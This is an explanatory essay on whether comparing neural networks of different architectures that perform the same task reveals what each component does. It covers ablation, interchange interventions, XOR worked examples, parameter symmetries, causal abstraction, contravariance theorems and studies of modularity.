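# Whether comparing differently built neural networks that perform the same task reveals what each component does

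## What is compared, and how a component's role might be inferred

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple numerical units joined by weighted connections. An automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the network performs some task, such as naming the object in a photograph or continuing a text. Networks with quite different designs can learn the same task, often about equally well. Researchers compare them, hoping that the similarities and differences will show what each part does.

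Biologists have used this kind of comparison successfully. In The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, the neuroscientist Alex Williams gives the example of the kidney. In the 1960s, scientists found that species with a thicker renal medulla, the inner region of the kidney, can produce more concentrated urine. Comparing desert and non-desert mammals then helped confirm and refine the modern account of how the kidney works. Williams argues that the thickness mattered only because it pointed to a mechanism, and he wants measures of similarity between neural systems to meet the same standard.

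Networks are easier to experiment on than kidneys. *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (Yang and Wang, 2020) points out that retraining a network with a different design is fairly straightforward, whereas re-running evolution is hard. But a kidney's parts are visible, while the parts a designer names in a network may not be the ones that do separate jobs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, reports that single units often respond to several unrelated things and that larger built-in parts are little more specialized. Much of what follows depends on a network's modularity, the degree to which it divides into parts with separate functions.

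### Architecture and training

The architecture is the design of a network before training: its kinds of layers and how they connect. It settles which connections exist but not how strong they are. The strengths, or weights, start as random numbers. Training runs the network on examples, computes a single number L for how wrong its outputs are, and moves every weight θ a small step in the direction that lowers L:

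Δθ = −η ∂L/∂θ

Here η is the step size. No one assigns a job to any component, meaning any identifiable part of the network, from a single unit to a whole layer. The trained network depends on the data, the design and the random start (the "seed"), so two runs of the same design with different seeds produce different networks.

The most basic architecture is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and passes the result through a nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Yang and Wang note that an MLP with enough units can in theory approximate any function, though training may miss good solutions. We can therefore infer very little about what an MLP computes from its design.

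Text and other sequences need a way to bring in what came earlier. A recurrent network reads one item at a time and carries a state r forward, with the same weights at every step:

rₜ = f(W rₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b)

Everything the network retains about the past has to fit into r.

The Transformer, the design behind most current language models, avoids that bottleneck. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. Every layer computes a result from these vectors and adds it to them, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Two kinds of component, attention heads and MLP layers, write to it. An attention head copies information from selected earlier positions to the current one. It computes a "query" for the current token and a "key" and a "value" for each available token, gives each available token a weight αᵢ that grows with the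 match between its key and the query, and outputs the weighted sum of the values, Σ αᵢvᵢ. Yang and Wang compare this to looking up a word in a dictionary. An MLP layer works on each position separately, so only the heads move information from one token to another.

A state space model (SSM), such as Mamba, goes back to a memory h of fixed size, with a linear update:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ,  yₜ = Cₜhₜ

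In Mamba, the current token influences these matrices, so the memory can retain some tokens while others fade. The memory stays the same size regardless of the text's length, while a Transformer stores keys and values for every earlier token. Mamba also has a short convolution, which mixes each token with the few tokens just before it. Hybrid models combine attention layers with state space or other recurrent layers.

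For images, the older design is the convolutional network, which applies one small grid of weights at every location and so processes an object the same way wherever it appears. A vision Transformer cuts the image into patches and treats each patch as a token. Its heads can copy information between any two patches from the first layer on. It has to learn any bias towards neighbouring pixels largely from its training data, whereas the convolutional network has that bias built in.

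### Three senses of "what a component does"

People who ask what a component does may want to know how much performance depends on it, what information could be read from its activations (the numbers it outputs on a given input), or which step it performs in the procedure that leads from input to output. All three are called functional role, but knowing one doesn't necessarily reveal the others.

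A normalisation layer, for example, rescales activations to keep them in a workable range. A network might fail badly without it, but that would not explain how the network recognises a dog. Conversely, a component may carry information that the rest of the network never uses, a problem Sharkey and colleagues warn about at length. They describe a component's functional role by what makes it activate, by what its activation does downstream, or preferably by both, though establishing a step in an algorithm requires both.

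*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) applies the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of description to neural networks and illustrates them with a cash register. At the level of computation, the register adds. At the level of algorithm, it might add decimal digits from the right and carry. At the level of implementation, it does so with gears or silicon. Two networks of different architecture that perform the same task match in what they compute, at least on the inputs tested, and differ in implementation by construction. Whether they use the same algorithm is unknown, because a mechanical and an electronic register may both carry decimal digits, while two electronic ones may use different number systems.

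Most of the evidence comes from four kinds of measurement. One is ablation, which means disabling a component of a trained network, for instance by setting its output to zero, and measuring what changes. The result most directly shows how much performance depends on the component.

An interchange intervention replaces a component's activation with the one it has on another input. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, the experimenter inserts activations from "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is" and checks whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. This test can detect what differs between the two prompts but not what they have in common, such as that the answer is a city.

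A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a chosen piece of information from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it.

A similarity score measures, as a single number, how similar two networks' activations are over the same inputs. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, distinguish this representational similarity from functional similarity, which is how similar the networks' outputs are. Yang and Wang describe one method that computes the distances between each network's responses to every pair of inputs, then correlates the two networks' lists of distances.

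### Agreement and difference

John Stuart Mill set out the logic of such comparisons in 1843, and it has changed little since. In inference by agreement, researchers look for something shared by networks that all succeed at a task. If the networks have little else in common, the task probably requires it. This condition matters because common training data, a common training method or designers' habits can also make networks alike. The universality hypothesis, an ambitious form of this idea, holds that different networks learn the same internal features and circuits.

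Inference by difference compares two networks that are alike except for one part. Any difference in their behaviour is probably due to that part. But one can seldom change only one thing. Removing a layer also removes its weights and alters the course of training, and the remaining layers may learn to do the missing layer's work. A part may therefore contribute to a network's behaviour even if removing it changes nothing.

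Both inferences need a seed control, which compares two networks of the same architecture trained from different random starts. For inference by difference, the control shows how much two networks differ when no part has changed, and only a difference larger than that can count as the effect of the part. For inference by agreement, a single successful network without the shared property refutes the claim that the task requires it, and training from another seed is the easiest way to look for one. The control also helps interpret similarity scores, since a score between two architectures means little without the score between two networks of the same architecture.

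In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) joined pairs of convolutional networks that had the same architecture but different random initializations. They used a single "stitching" layer, which multiplies one network's activations by a matrix and adds a constant. The activations matched with surprisingly high accuracy. This is evidence that the two networks hold much the same information at that depth, but because the layer can recombine units freely, it does not show that any one unit has a counterpart in the other network.

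Biologists call parts homologous if they come from the same part in a common ancestor, as a bat's wing and a human arm do. Parts that do similar work but arose separately, like the wings of insects and birds, are analogous. Kist (2026) applies these terms to neural networks in *Measuring Neural Network Similarity*. In this usage, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, convolutional networks of one family that differ in depth, are homologues, while a convolutional network and a vision Transformer that classify the same images are analogues. Kist calls the analogies "conceptual rather than literal". The paper is an opinion article still under peer review, and both reviewers have so far approved it only with reservations.

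These terms are still useful, within limits. Networks trained from scratch inherit only a design. Two attention heads in separately trained Transformers are homologous in the sense that a designer put the same kind of part in both, but the heads may or may not do the same thing. Kist illustrates this with an MLP that has two inputs, two hidden units and one output, and can compute the logical functions AND, OR or XOR depending only on its weights.

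### Three networks that compute XOR

XOR, or "exclusive or", outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and otherwise 0. It has a long history as a test case because a network with a single layer cannot compute it, a criticism that *Logical Activation Functions* (2021) traces to Minsky and Papert in 1969. The reason fits in a line. For any weighted sum plus a constant, the outputs at (0,0) and (1,1) add up to the same total as the outputs at (0,1) and (1,0), whereas XOR needs totals of 0 and 2. Here are three networks that manage it:

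- Network 1: ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- Network 2: ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- Network 3: x₁ + x₂ − 2(x₁ × x₂)

Networks 1 and 2 have the same architecture, two ReLU units and a weighted sum, and differ only in their weights. *Introduction to Engineering Mathematics and Analysis* (2023) gives Network 2's formula as one of infinitely many solutions. Network 3 has a different architecture, with a direct path that adds the inputs and a unit that multiplies them.

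In Network 1, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) counts how many inputs are on. Call it the counting unit. ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 only if both inputs are on, so call it the both-on unit. Ablating each part of each network in turn gives these outputs:

| Network | (0,0) | (0,1) | (1,0) | (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three, intact | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Network 1 without its both-on unit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Network 3 without its product unit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
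| Network 1 without its counting unit | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Network 3 without its direct sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Network 2 without ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Network 2 without ReLU(x₂ − x₁) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Removing the both-on unit causes the same deficit as removing the product unit, so the two units correspond. The two parts that add correspond for the same reason. An interchange intervention supports the match between the units. When either network runs on (1,0) but its both-on or product unit is given the activation it has on (1,1), the output drops from 1 to −1. Networks 1 and 3 both count the inputs and then correct the count when both are on, so the comparison works here even though their architectures differ.

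Network 2 has no matching part. One of its units responds when only the first input is on, the other when only the second is, and deleting either unit makes the network get that unit's case wrong. The two units together don't carry a both-on signal either, because both output 0 on (0,0) and on (1,1), so no probe of them could tell those inputs apart. Network 1's units distinguish (0,0) from (1,1) but have identical activations on (0,1) and (1,0), which Network 2's units distinguish. With straight-line distances, the similarity recipe above gives a correlation of 1 between Networks 1 and 3 and about −0.89 between Networks 1 and 2, although all three networks behave identically.

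Network 2 computes XOR without a part that detects when both inputs are on. A researcher who had seen only Networks 1 and 3 could wrongly infer by agreement that XOR requires such a part, because both networks have one despite their different designs. All solutions share only some nonlinearity and, if the network is a single layer of ReLUs, more than one unit. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) proves that one ReLU unit cannot compute XOR. An output of 0 at (0,0) requires the unit's constant b to be zero or negative, and an output of 1 with a single input on requires each weight to be 1 − b. The output at (1,1) is therefore 2 − b, which is at least 2 when it should be 0.

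A researcher who had seen only Networks 2 and 3 would make a different mistake by attributing the change of method to the product unit. Network 1 has no product unit, but it uses the same method as Network 3 on these inputs. Comparing Networks 1 and 2, as a seed control does, would reveal the mistake because they share an architecture but use different methods.

Parts that correspond on every input of a task can still be different functions. Even the good match between Networks 1 and 3 holds only for the four inputs in the table. At (½, ½), the both-on unit outputs 0 and the product unit outputs ¼, while the complete Networks 1, 2 and 3 output 1, 0 and ½.

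These weights are hand-picked, but training also produces different solutions. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) reports that 296 two-unit ReLU networks that converged when trained on XOR fell into six qualitatively distinct types. The variety was limited. Each unit has a straight boundary where it switches on, and of the 592 units, only 19 had a boundary at an unusual distance and only 2 at an unusual angle. Training with enough random seeds might therefore find every common solution to a task this small. That would not settle what each component does, because *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) finds several equally good accounts of the algorithm inside one trained XOR network.

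## Theoretical limits on inferring internal parts from shared behaviour

The XOR networks had two hidden units each, so it was easy to see that Networks 1 and 2 worked differently. Nobody can inspect a large network that way, so it would help to know in general how far equal behaviour constrains a network's internal parts. Several theorems are relevant, and the simplest takes one line of algebra to prove.

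### Two networks that add

Take a network with no nonlinear function. A matrix W₁ turns the input x into hidden activations h = W₁x, and a second matrix W₂ turns those into the output W₂W₁x. Now choose any invertible matrix A, which amounts to a reversible mixing of the hidden units, and build another network with the weights AW₁ and W₂A⁻¹. Its output is

(W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁)x = W₂(A⁻¹A)W₁x = W₂W₁x

The two networks give the same output for every possible input, but the hidden activations have changed from h to Ah. Almost any square matrix works as A, so the change can be large.

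Suppose the first network adds two numbers, x₁ and x₂, by holding each in its own hidden unit and summing the units. If A replaces these units with their sum and difference, the new hidden units hold x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. W₂A⁻¹ is then (1, 0), so the output equals the first new unit and does not depend on the second. Ablating either original unit removes one number from the sum, whereas ablating the first new unit removes the whole sum and ablating the second changes nothing.

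Some common measurements do not detect this at all. If a linear probe can read something from h, a probe with adjusted weights can read it from Ah. This particular A also multiplies every distance between inputs by √2, so the two networks' lists of distances have a correlation of 1.

Most of this freedom disappears once a nonlinear function f sits between the two matrices, because A⁻¹ can no longer cancel A. One exception is an A that only reorders the units. Because f acts on each unit separately, W₂A⁻¹f(AW₁x) still equals W₂f(W₁x), so a layer of n units has n! equivalent orderings. Each unit still computes the same thing after reordering, but there is no reason to expect unit 17 of one network to correspond to unit 17 of another.

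In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) list several more changes of this kind that ReLU networks allow. One can multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. One can also duplicate a unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies, or add a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero. Such an added unit can respond to anything.

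### When similar activations indicate similar functions

Braun and colleagues described every optimal solution of the two-layer linear network. They assumed a squared-error loss and a hidden layer at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output, but nothing about the data or the training method.

The solutions fall into four classes, depending on what they minimise besides training error. General solutions minimise nothing else, while least-squares solutions also keep the overall map W₂W₁ as small as possible. In both classes, the hidden activations are nearly arbitrary. For example, for a task that links items to their places in a hierarchy, the researchers chose an optimal solution in which the items' hidden activations form the shape of an elephant.

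The other two classes are much stricter. One minimises the combined size of the hidden activations and the output weights, and the other minimises the combined size of the two weight matrices. In both classes, the training data fully determine how similar the hidden-layer representations of any two inputs are, and in the hierarchy task those similarities reflect the hierarchy.

Braun and colleagues moved networks at random among the solutions in a class, changing their weights but not the function they computed. Similarity scores involving the looser solutions fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. Scores within a strict class stayed steady, but networks from the two different strict classes scored as imperfectly similar even when they computed the same function. The researchers also used linear regression to predict one network's activations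 from another's, and the result depended more on the class of solution than on whether the networks computed the same function.

Why, then, do trained networks so often have activations that reflect the task? Good performance on new data cannot be the reason in this setting, because the network's predictions depend only on the product W₂W₁, which A leaves alone. Robustness to noisy inputs fails for the same reason. Noise of variance σ² in the inputs adds

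(σ²/2) ‖W₂W₁‖²

to the expected loss, where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries, and this again contains only the product. Noise in the weights is different. With suitably scaled noise, it adds a term proportional to

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

where X holds the training inputs. That quantity does change with A, and only the solutions with the smallest activations and output weights minimise it.

Pressure towards small or robust weights is therefore a reason to expect two networks to be alike inside, but good test scores are not. Braun and colleagues note that ordinary training may supply such pressure, though their analysis does not cover how training reaches a solution. Even the strict classes determine the activations only up to a rotation or reflection. The two adding networks differ by exactly a reflection and a change of scale, so units can do different jobs even when the similarity matrix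 is fixed.

The researchers tested how much of this carries over to a nonlinear network. They trained one with 1,024 hidden ReLU units on handwritten digits, then altered its weights until its activations on 1,024 training images resembled a picture of two elephants. The predicted digit stayed the same for every image in the training set. No one would expect training alone to produce this pattern, but it shows how little the correct labels constrain the hidden layer.

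### Counting the explanations of one network

Researchers want to know which algorithm a network implements, so it may be better to compare algorithms than weights and activations. This could work if a given network implements only one algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* describes a direct test of that assumption on a trained XOR network with two hidden layers of three units, which is small enough to search exhaustively.

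In the first search, the researchers started with the network's parts and looked for algorithms they could implement. They listed every circuit, meaning a subset of the units and connections that links inputs to output, and ran each one with the rest of the network deleted. Of these circuits, 85 still computed XOR perfectly. The researchers then tried to read each unit in these 85 circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. A reading counted as consistent if they could divide the unit's activations into zeros and ones so that its value always followed, by the gate's rules, from the values of the units feeding it. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total.

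The second search started with algorithms and looked for the parts of the network that implement them. XOR can be written as many formulas, such as "either input, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first." For this network, the researchers took two candidate formulas and used interchange interventions to test every possible assignment of their intermediate gates to groups of units. Each assignment's score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's output under the same swap. In total, 159 assignments scored 100%, including some for each formula.

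The figure of 45,543 is not a count of rival algorithms, because the researchers treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different units. The smaller number is a more serious problem, because both candidate formulas passed a strict causal test in the same network. Passing that test therefore cannot establish which algorithm a network uses, or which gate a particular unit implements.

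When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first kind of search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one assignment, and none had exactly one circuit reading. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers could search only the last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits.

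Using sparsity to pick the simplest explanation didn't single one out either. Accepting any explanation that predicts and controls the network's behaviour may be enough for engineering, but it leaves open what each component does, because the same unit can have different functions in two explanations that predict equally well. The experiments used toy networks, and nobody has shown whether the ambiguity is as bad in a large language model.

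### Matching any algorithm to any network

The searches above assigned whole units to gates. But information often lies in a direction across many units, so researchers usually allow the activations to be transformed before matching them to gates. The general theory behind such tests is causal abstraction. An algorithm abstracts a network if the network's internal states can be translated into the algorithm's variables so that interventions on either have matching effects.

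A researcher chooses an invertible function φ, the alignment map, and assigns some of the new coordinates φ(h) to each variable of the algorithm. To test this assignment with an interchange intervention, the researcher replaces the coordinates assigned to a variable, applies φ⁻¹ to get back to ordinary activations, and checks whether the network's output matches the algorithm's output after the same replacement.

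If φ changes nothing, the coordinates are single units. If φ is a rotation, they are directions. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be that simple, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if it can be any invertible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then abstracts any network that performs the task, given five assumptions:

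- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no information about the input gets lost.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If every input has its own activation, φ can in effect identify the input and encode the algorithm's variables in the new coordinates. After a replacement, φ⁻¹ can map to an activation that produces whatever output the algorithm requires. The agreement is perfect, but φ itself implements the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. They argue that the assumptions are realistic, with some exceptions, and show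 that Transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second, ignoring rounding.

Because a theorem about what exists may not matter in practice, Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. Their main language task was to complete a sentence in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the answer is Juana. The candidate algorithm works out which of two patterns the names follow and answers accordingly. They tested it on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with at least 160 million parameters had learned the task. With a flexible φ, the algorithm nevertheless aligned with models of every size, and it aligned perfectly with models whose weights were still random. A random network doesn't implement an algorithm for this task, so a perfect score in this test gave no information about the network.

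The alignment failed when the names in the test sentences didn't occur in the sentences used to train φ. Testing on new kinds of input is therefore a useful check, though the theorem doesn't specify which maps will pass it. In a separate task about whether pairs of vectors are equal, one of the three candidate algorithms stayed near 50% under every kind of map. The researchers attributed this to a φ with too little capacity.

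The most common remedy is to restrict φ, usually to linear maps. This makes the claim non-trivial again, because a linear map can fail. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, whereas the most flexible map scored nearly 100% throughout. Sutter and colleagues have the intuition that the linear maps were tracking something real, but say they cannot justify it formally. They also report that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. In addition, linear maps will miss anything a network encodes nonlinearly, and some evidence suggests that networks do encode things this way.

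Restricting the maps to simple ones doesn't guarantee a unique answer either. The XOR searches assigned whole units to gates, which is even simpler than a linear map, and still found two algorithms in one network.

### Harder tasks, fewer solutions

Another reply is that these limits apply to easy tasks but not to hard ones. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, argue that the harder a task is, the fewer networks can do it, and so the more alike any two successful networks are likely to be. They call this the contravariance principle. In their example, many kinds of network can tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer can sort real photographs into a thousand categories. They advise neuroscientists to study difficult, realistic tasks from the start, because a simplified task may have many largely unrelated solutions.

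Cao and Yamins define task A as harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. This makes the principle that harder tasks have fewer solutions true by definition, as they acknowledge. They call the strategy of using harder tasks a heuristic and do not claim that any task has a unique solution. The smaller set of solutions can still be very large and varied. However demanding a linear task is, each solution still has all the equivalent versions that an invertible matrix can produce. A harder task also does not remove duplicated or idle units from a wide ReLU network.

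Some evidence does support their view. When the XOR researchers trained networks of a fixed size on several logic gates at once, the number of valid explanations fell as they added gates, up to about four. Beyond that, they could detect no further change.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turn the principle into theorems by also assuming that the networks are minimal, meaning roughly that their layers contain no redundant units. They distinguish weak alignment, in which a linear map plus a constant turns one network's activations into the other's, from strong alignment, in which single units match one to one, apart from scale.

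Their first theorem concerns two networks that are weakly aligned at two successive layers. A ReLU unit produces a kink in the next layer's response at the point where its input crosses zero. An invertible linear map cannot remove a kink, so the other network must have a unit with a kink in the same place. The fraction of units that match one to one is therefore at least

m / d

where d is the width of the layer and m is the smallest number of its units whose nonlinearity the task forces a network to use. If a task needs at least 600 such units and the layer has 1,000, at least 60% of them must match. A task with only a few isolated inputs, like XOR with its four, leaves the kinks invisible.

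That theorem assumes similar activations. A second theorem assumes only weak alignment at the last layer compared, which is closer to assuming equal behaviour. If the layers are minimal, strong alignment then spreads backwards one layer at a time. This holds for all weights outside a set that randomly chosen weights have zero probability of falling in. The proof also covers networks of different depths and widths if their layers can be paired step by step. In Transformers, the result applies to attention heads and to the units inside MLP layers, but not to the individual coordinates of the residual stream.

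If real networks met these conditions, comparing them would tell us a good deal about single components, but whether they do is an open question. Yamins and Nayebi argue that large models probably use many of their units, since making models larger keeps improving them. They offer this as a plausible guess and suggest testing it by pruning networks and retraining narrower ones. They also leave open whether training steers weights towards the exceptional set. There is also no obvious way to pair the steps of a convolutional network with those of a Transformer, which limits how far the theorems apply to comparisons between the most different architectures.

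### Comparing algorithms without naming them

Even if one network can support several explanations, a researcher might be able to tell whether two networks support the same ones. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call this interpretive equivalence. An interpretation is a description of the algorithm at a chosen level of detail, and its implementations are all the networks it correctly describes. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. To allow for approximate equivalence, Sun and Toneva measure the distance D between the two sets of implementations, which is the greatest distance from any member of one set to the nearest member of the other.

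Nobody can list all the implementations, so the Congruity algorithm samples them. It generates variants of each model by changing components that don't affect the behaviour under study. It then measures how often two variants of one model are at least as similar to each other as one of them is to a variant of the other model. If the models share an interpretation, this should happen about half the time, giving a score of 1. If it always happens, the score is 0.

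Two inequalities connect this to theory. Let d be the error left when one fits each model's activations linearly to the other's. Then, under their assumptions,

D ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + 2ω + d + s

D ≥ (d − s) / (L + 1)

Here κ₁ and κ₂ measure how widely the implementations of each interpretation vary, and ω is the error in recovering the relevant parts of a circuit from the activations. The term s combines the error in relating each model's activations linearly to its outputs with the difference between the models' outputs. L limits how much a small change in a circuit can change the activations.

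By the second inequality, a large enough difference in activations means that the interpretations differ. The first inequality shows that similar activations imply similar interpretations only when κ₁ and κ₂ are small. The vague description "it gives the right answer" fits almost any successful network, so its κ is very large and similar activations don't guarantee similar interpretations. The same happens if every possible alignment map is allowed, as Sun and Toneva note, citing a theorem by Sutter and colleagues.

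The first test of Congruity used six hand-coded Transformers, so the algorithm in each was known. All six decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting the list and two by counting. The test compared 100 variants of each, all at least 96% accurate. Variants of the same program scored high. Pairs of different sorting programs averaged 0.43, while pairs of one sorting and one counting program averaged 0.01. This is good evidence that activations can distinguish algorithms that behaviour cannot, at least among programs written to be different.

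The test on real language models used a name-completion task like the one in the mango sentence. Earlier studies had found one circuit in two sizes of GPT-2 and a different one across the Pythia models. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two of the Pythia models scored unexpectedly high against a GPT-2 model, and Sun and Toneva could only guess why. If the result holds up, a researcher could work out the algorithm in Pythia-160M and apply the explanation to Pythia-2.8B, which is more than fifteen times larger.

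Sun and Toneva also compared how GPT-2 predicts text with how it labels parts of speech. The score was 0.48 over all tokens, and higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, where grammar plausibly matters most.

Measuring congruity doesn't require stating the algorithm, but it does require knowing which components can safely be changed. For the name-completion task, Sun and Toneva identified those components using the circuits from the earlier studies, but the XOR searches show that a network can have many valid circuits. The congruity score also can't show what any single component does. It compares activations only up to a linear transformation, so it can't distinguish the two adding networks, whose units perform different functions.

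## Whether trained networks divide into separate functional parts

Matching the components of two networks makes sense only if each component has its own role. If an attention head takes part in dozens of unrelated behaviours, a researcher studying one behaviour might find a component in another network that plays the same part in it, but the two components might have nothing else in common.

Researchers use the word "modular" in two senses. A network is structurally modular if its units form groups with dense or strong connections inside them and sparse or weak connections between them. It is functionally modular if each group serves one function. Researchers can calculate structural modularity from the weights alone, but functional modularity depends on what the network does with its inputs and on what counts as a function. Comparing networks component by component presupposes functional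 modularity. Much of the research below examines whether structural modularity is a sign of functional modularity.

### Looking for groups in the weights

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated a network as a graph in which each unit is a point and the absolute size of each weight is the strength of a connection. To score a division of the units into groups, they used the normalised cut, or n-cut:

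n-cut = Σ (weight leaving the group / total weight of the group)

The sum runs over all the groups. A group's total weight is the sum of the connection weights at each of its units, so a connection inside the group counts twice, once for each end. A low n-cut means most of the weight is on connections inside the groups.

For example, two networks might each have four units, A, B, C and D, and a total connection weight of 9. In the first, A–B and C–D each have strength 4, and B–C has strength 1. A's connections sum to 4 and B's to 5, so the group {A, B} has a total weight of 9, of which 1 leaves the group. The same is true of {C, D}, so the n-cut is 1/9 + 1/9, or about 0.22. The second network spreads its weight evenly over all six pairs, at 1.5 each. Four connections now run between the groups, so 6 of each group's 9 leaves it, and the n-cut is 6/9 + 6/9, or about 1.33.

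Any unevenness in the weights will produce some grouping by chance. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement, and grouped the shuffled networks in the same way. Small MLPs trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, often had a lower n-cut than all 50 of their shuffled versions. Six large convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, also had a lower n-cut than nearly all of their shuffled versions. But a mid-sized convolutional network trained on smaller photographs usually did not, unless its training combined dropout with pruning, which deletes weak connections.

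A network can be more modular than its shuffled versions without being very modular. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which *Clusterability in Neural Networks* later replaced, divided networks into four groups, so the highest possible n-cut was 4. Ten pruned networks trained on handwritten digits had an average n-cut of 2.00, compared with 2.04 for their shuffled versions. Divided by four, these averages mean that about 50% of a typical group's connection weight led out of it in the trained networks, and 51% in the shuffled ones. Training with dropout lowered the 50% to 46%. The paper describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

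The groups also need not correspond to parts of the task. The same paper describes networks trained on images of random noise with random labels, a task with no natural subtasks for the groups to perform. Most networks that failed to learn the labels were no more modular than their shuffled versions, but all ten that memorised a smaller set of labels were more modular than theirs.

### Finding the weights that a function needs

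A single unit may just pass along signals for several computations, so Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for groups of weights instead of groups of units. They froze a trained network's weights and gave each one an on-off switch. They then trained only the switches on one part of the task, with a penalty that favoured switching weights off. The weights that stay on form a subnetwork that can do that part of the task. Inverting the switches shows what the network can do without those weights.

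One study tested whether networks use different weights for different functions, and whether they reuse the same weights when they need the same function twice. It found some specialisation in networks trained both to add and to multiply two-digit numbers, keeping the last two digits of the result. The two operations shared fewer weights in the hidden layers than near the inputs and outputs. How cleanly they separated depended on the architecture. With only the weights for one operation switched on, an MLP tended to perform that operation even when the input specified the other. An LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control its memory, tended to give invalid answers, which suggests that its two operations were less separate.

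The networks mostly failed to reuse weights. In another task, they had to compute a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. One adder could have handled both, at least when the researchers presented one pair at a time, but the networks learned two. Removing the weights for a + b cut an MLP's accuracy on that sum to 20% and left its accuracy on c + d at 94%. For an LSTM, the figures were 2% and 100%. Removing the weights for c + d had the opposite effect, a pattern called a double dissociation, even though the two sets of weights performed the same function. Csordás and colleagues concluded that sharing depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on what the network had to compute. Two networks that add equally well could therefore contain different numbers of adders only because their designs feed in the numbers differently.

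Csordás and colleagues also trained switches for convolutional networks that sort photographs into ten classes, leaving out one class at a time. Without the weights that the switches turned off, accuracy on the missing class fell sharply, while accuracy on the others fell only slightly. A network without the weights specific to airplanes labelled airplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against a blue background. Those weights seem to have separated airplanes from other things that the network recognises partly by the same features, so they were probably not a complete airplane detector.

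### Grouping units by causes or by effects

Another approach is to group units that behave alike, but units can be alike in different ways. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, compared measures of upstream similarity, based on how two units respond to inputs, with measures of downstream similarity, based on how changes in the two units affect the output or the loss. For each measure, they searched for the grouping with the highest value of

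Q = Σ (e − a²)

where e is the share of all similarity that lies between units of the same group and a is the share that involves the group's units, counting each pair once for each member. Subtracting a² removes what one would expect by chance. Q works for connection weights too. The four-unit network with two strong pairs has Q = 8/9 − 1/2, or about 0.39, and the evenly connected one has Q = 3/9 − 1/2, or about −0.17. Two groups of equal weight can reach at most 0.5.

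In 249 small MLPs trained on handwritten digits, the upstream measures largely agreed with one another about which units belonged together, as did the downstream measures, but upstream and downstream measures rarely agreed with each other. Untrained networks showed the same disagreement, and training reduced it only slightly.

The two units of Network 2 in the XOR example are never active on the same input, but the output adds both activations in the same way. The units would therefore count as identical by a measure of downstream similarity but not by one of upstream similarity. If a component's functional role includes both what activates it and what it does, the components in a group found by either measure alone may not all have the same role.

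Lange and colleagues found that dropout raised Q more than anything else they tried, because units within a group became near copies of one another. They had expected it to lower Q by spreading each function over many units. They suggest this duplication may also explain why dropout lowered the n-cut in Filan and colleagues' work. If so, some of the apparent modularity in those networks came from redundancy rather than a division of labour.

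### Conditions for specialisation

These early studies looked for modules in networks that were already trained. More recent studies build modules into the network, or change how it is trained, to find out when specialisation appears.

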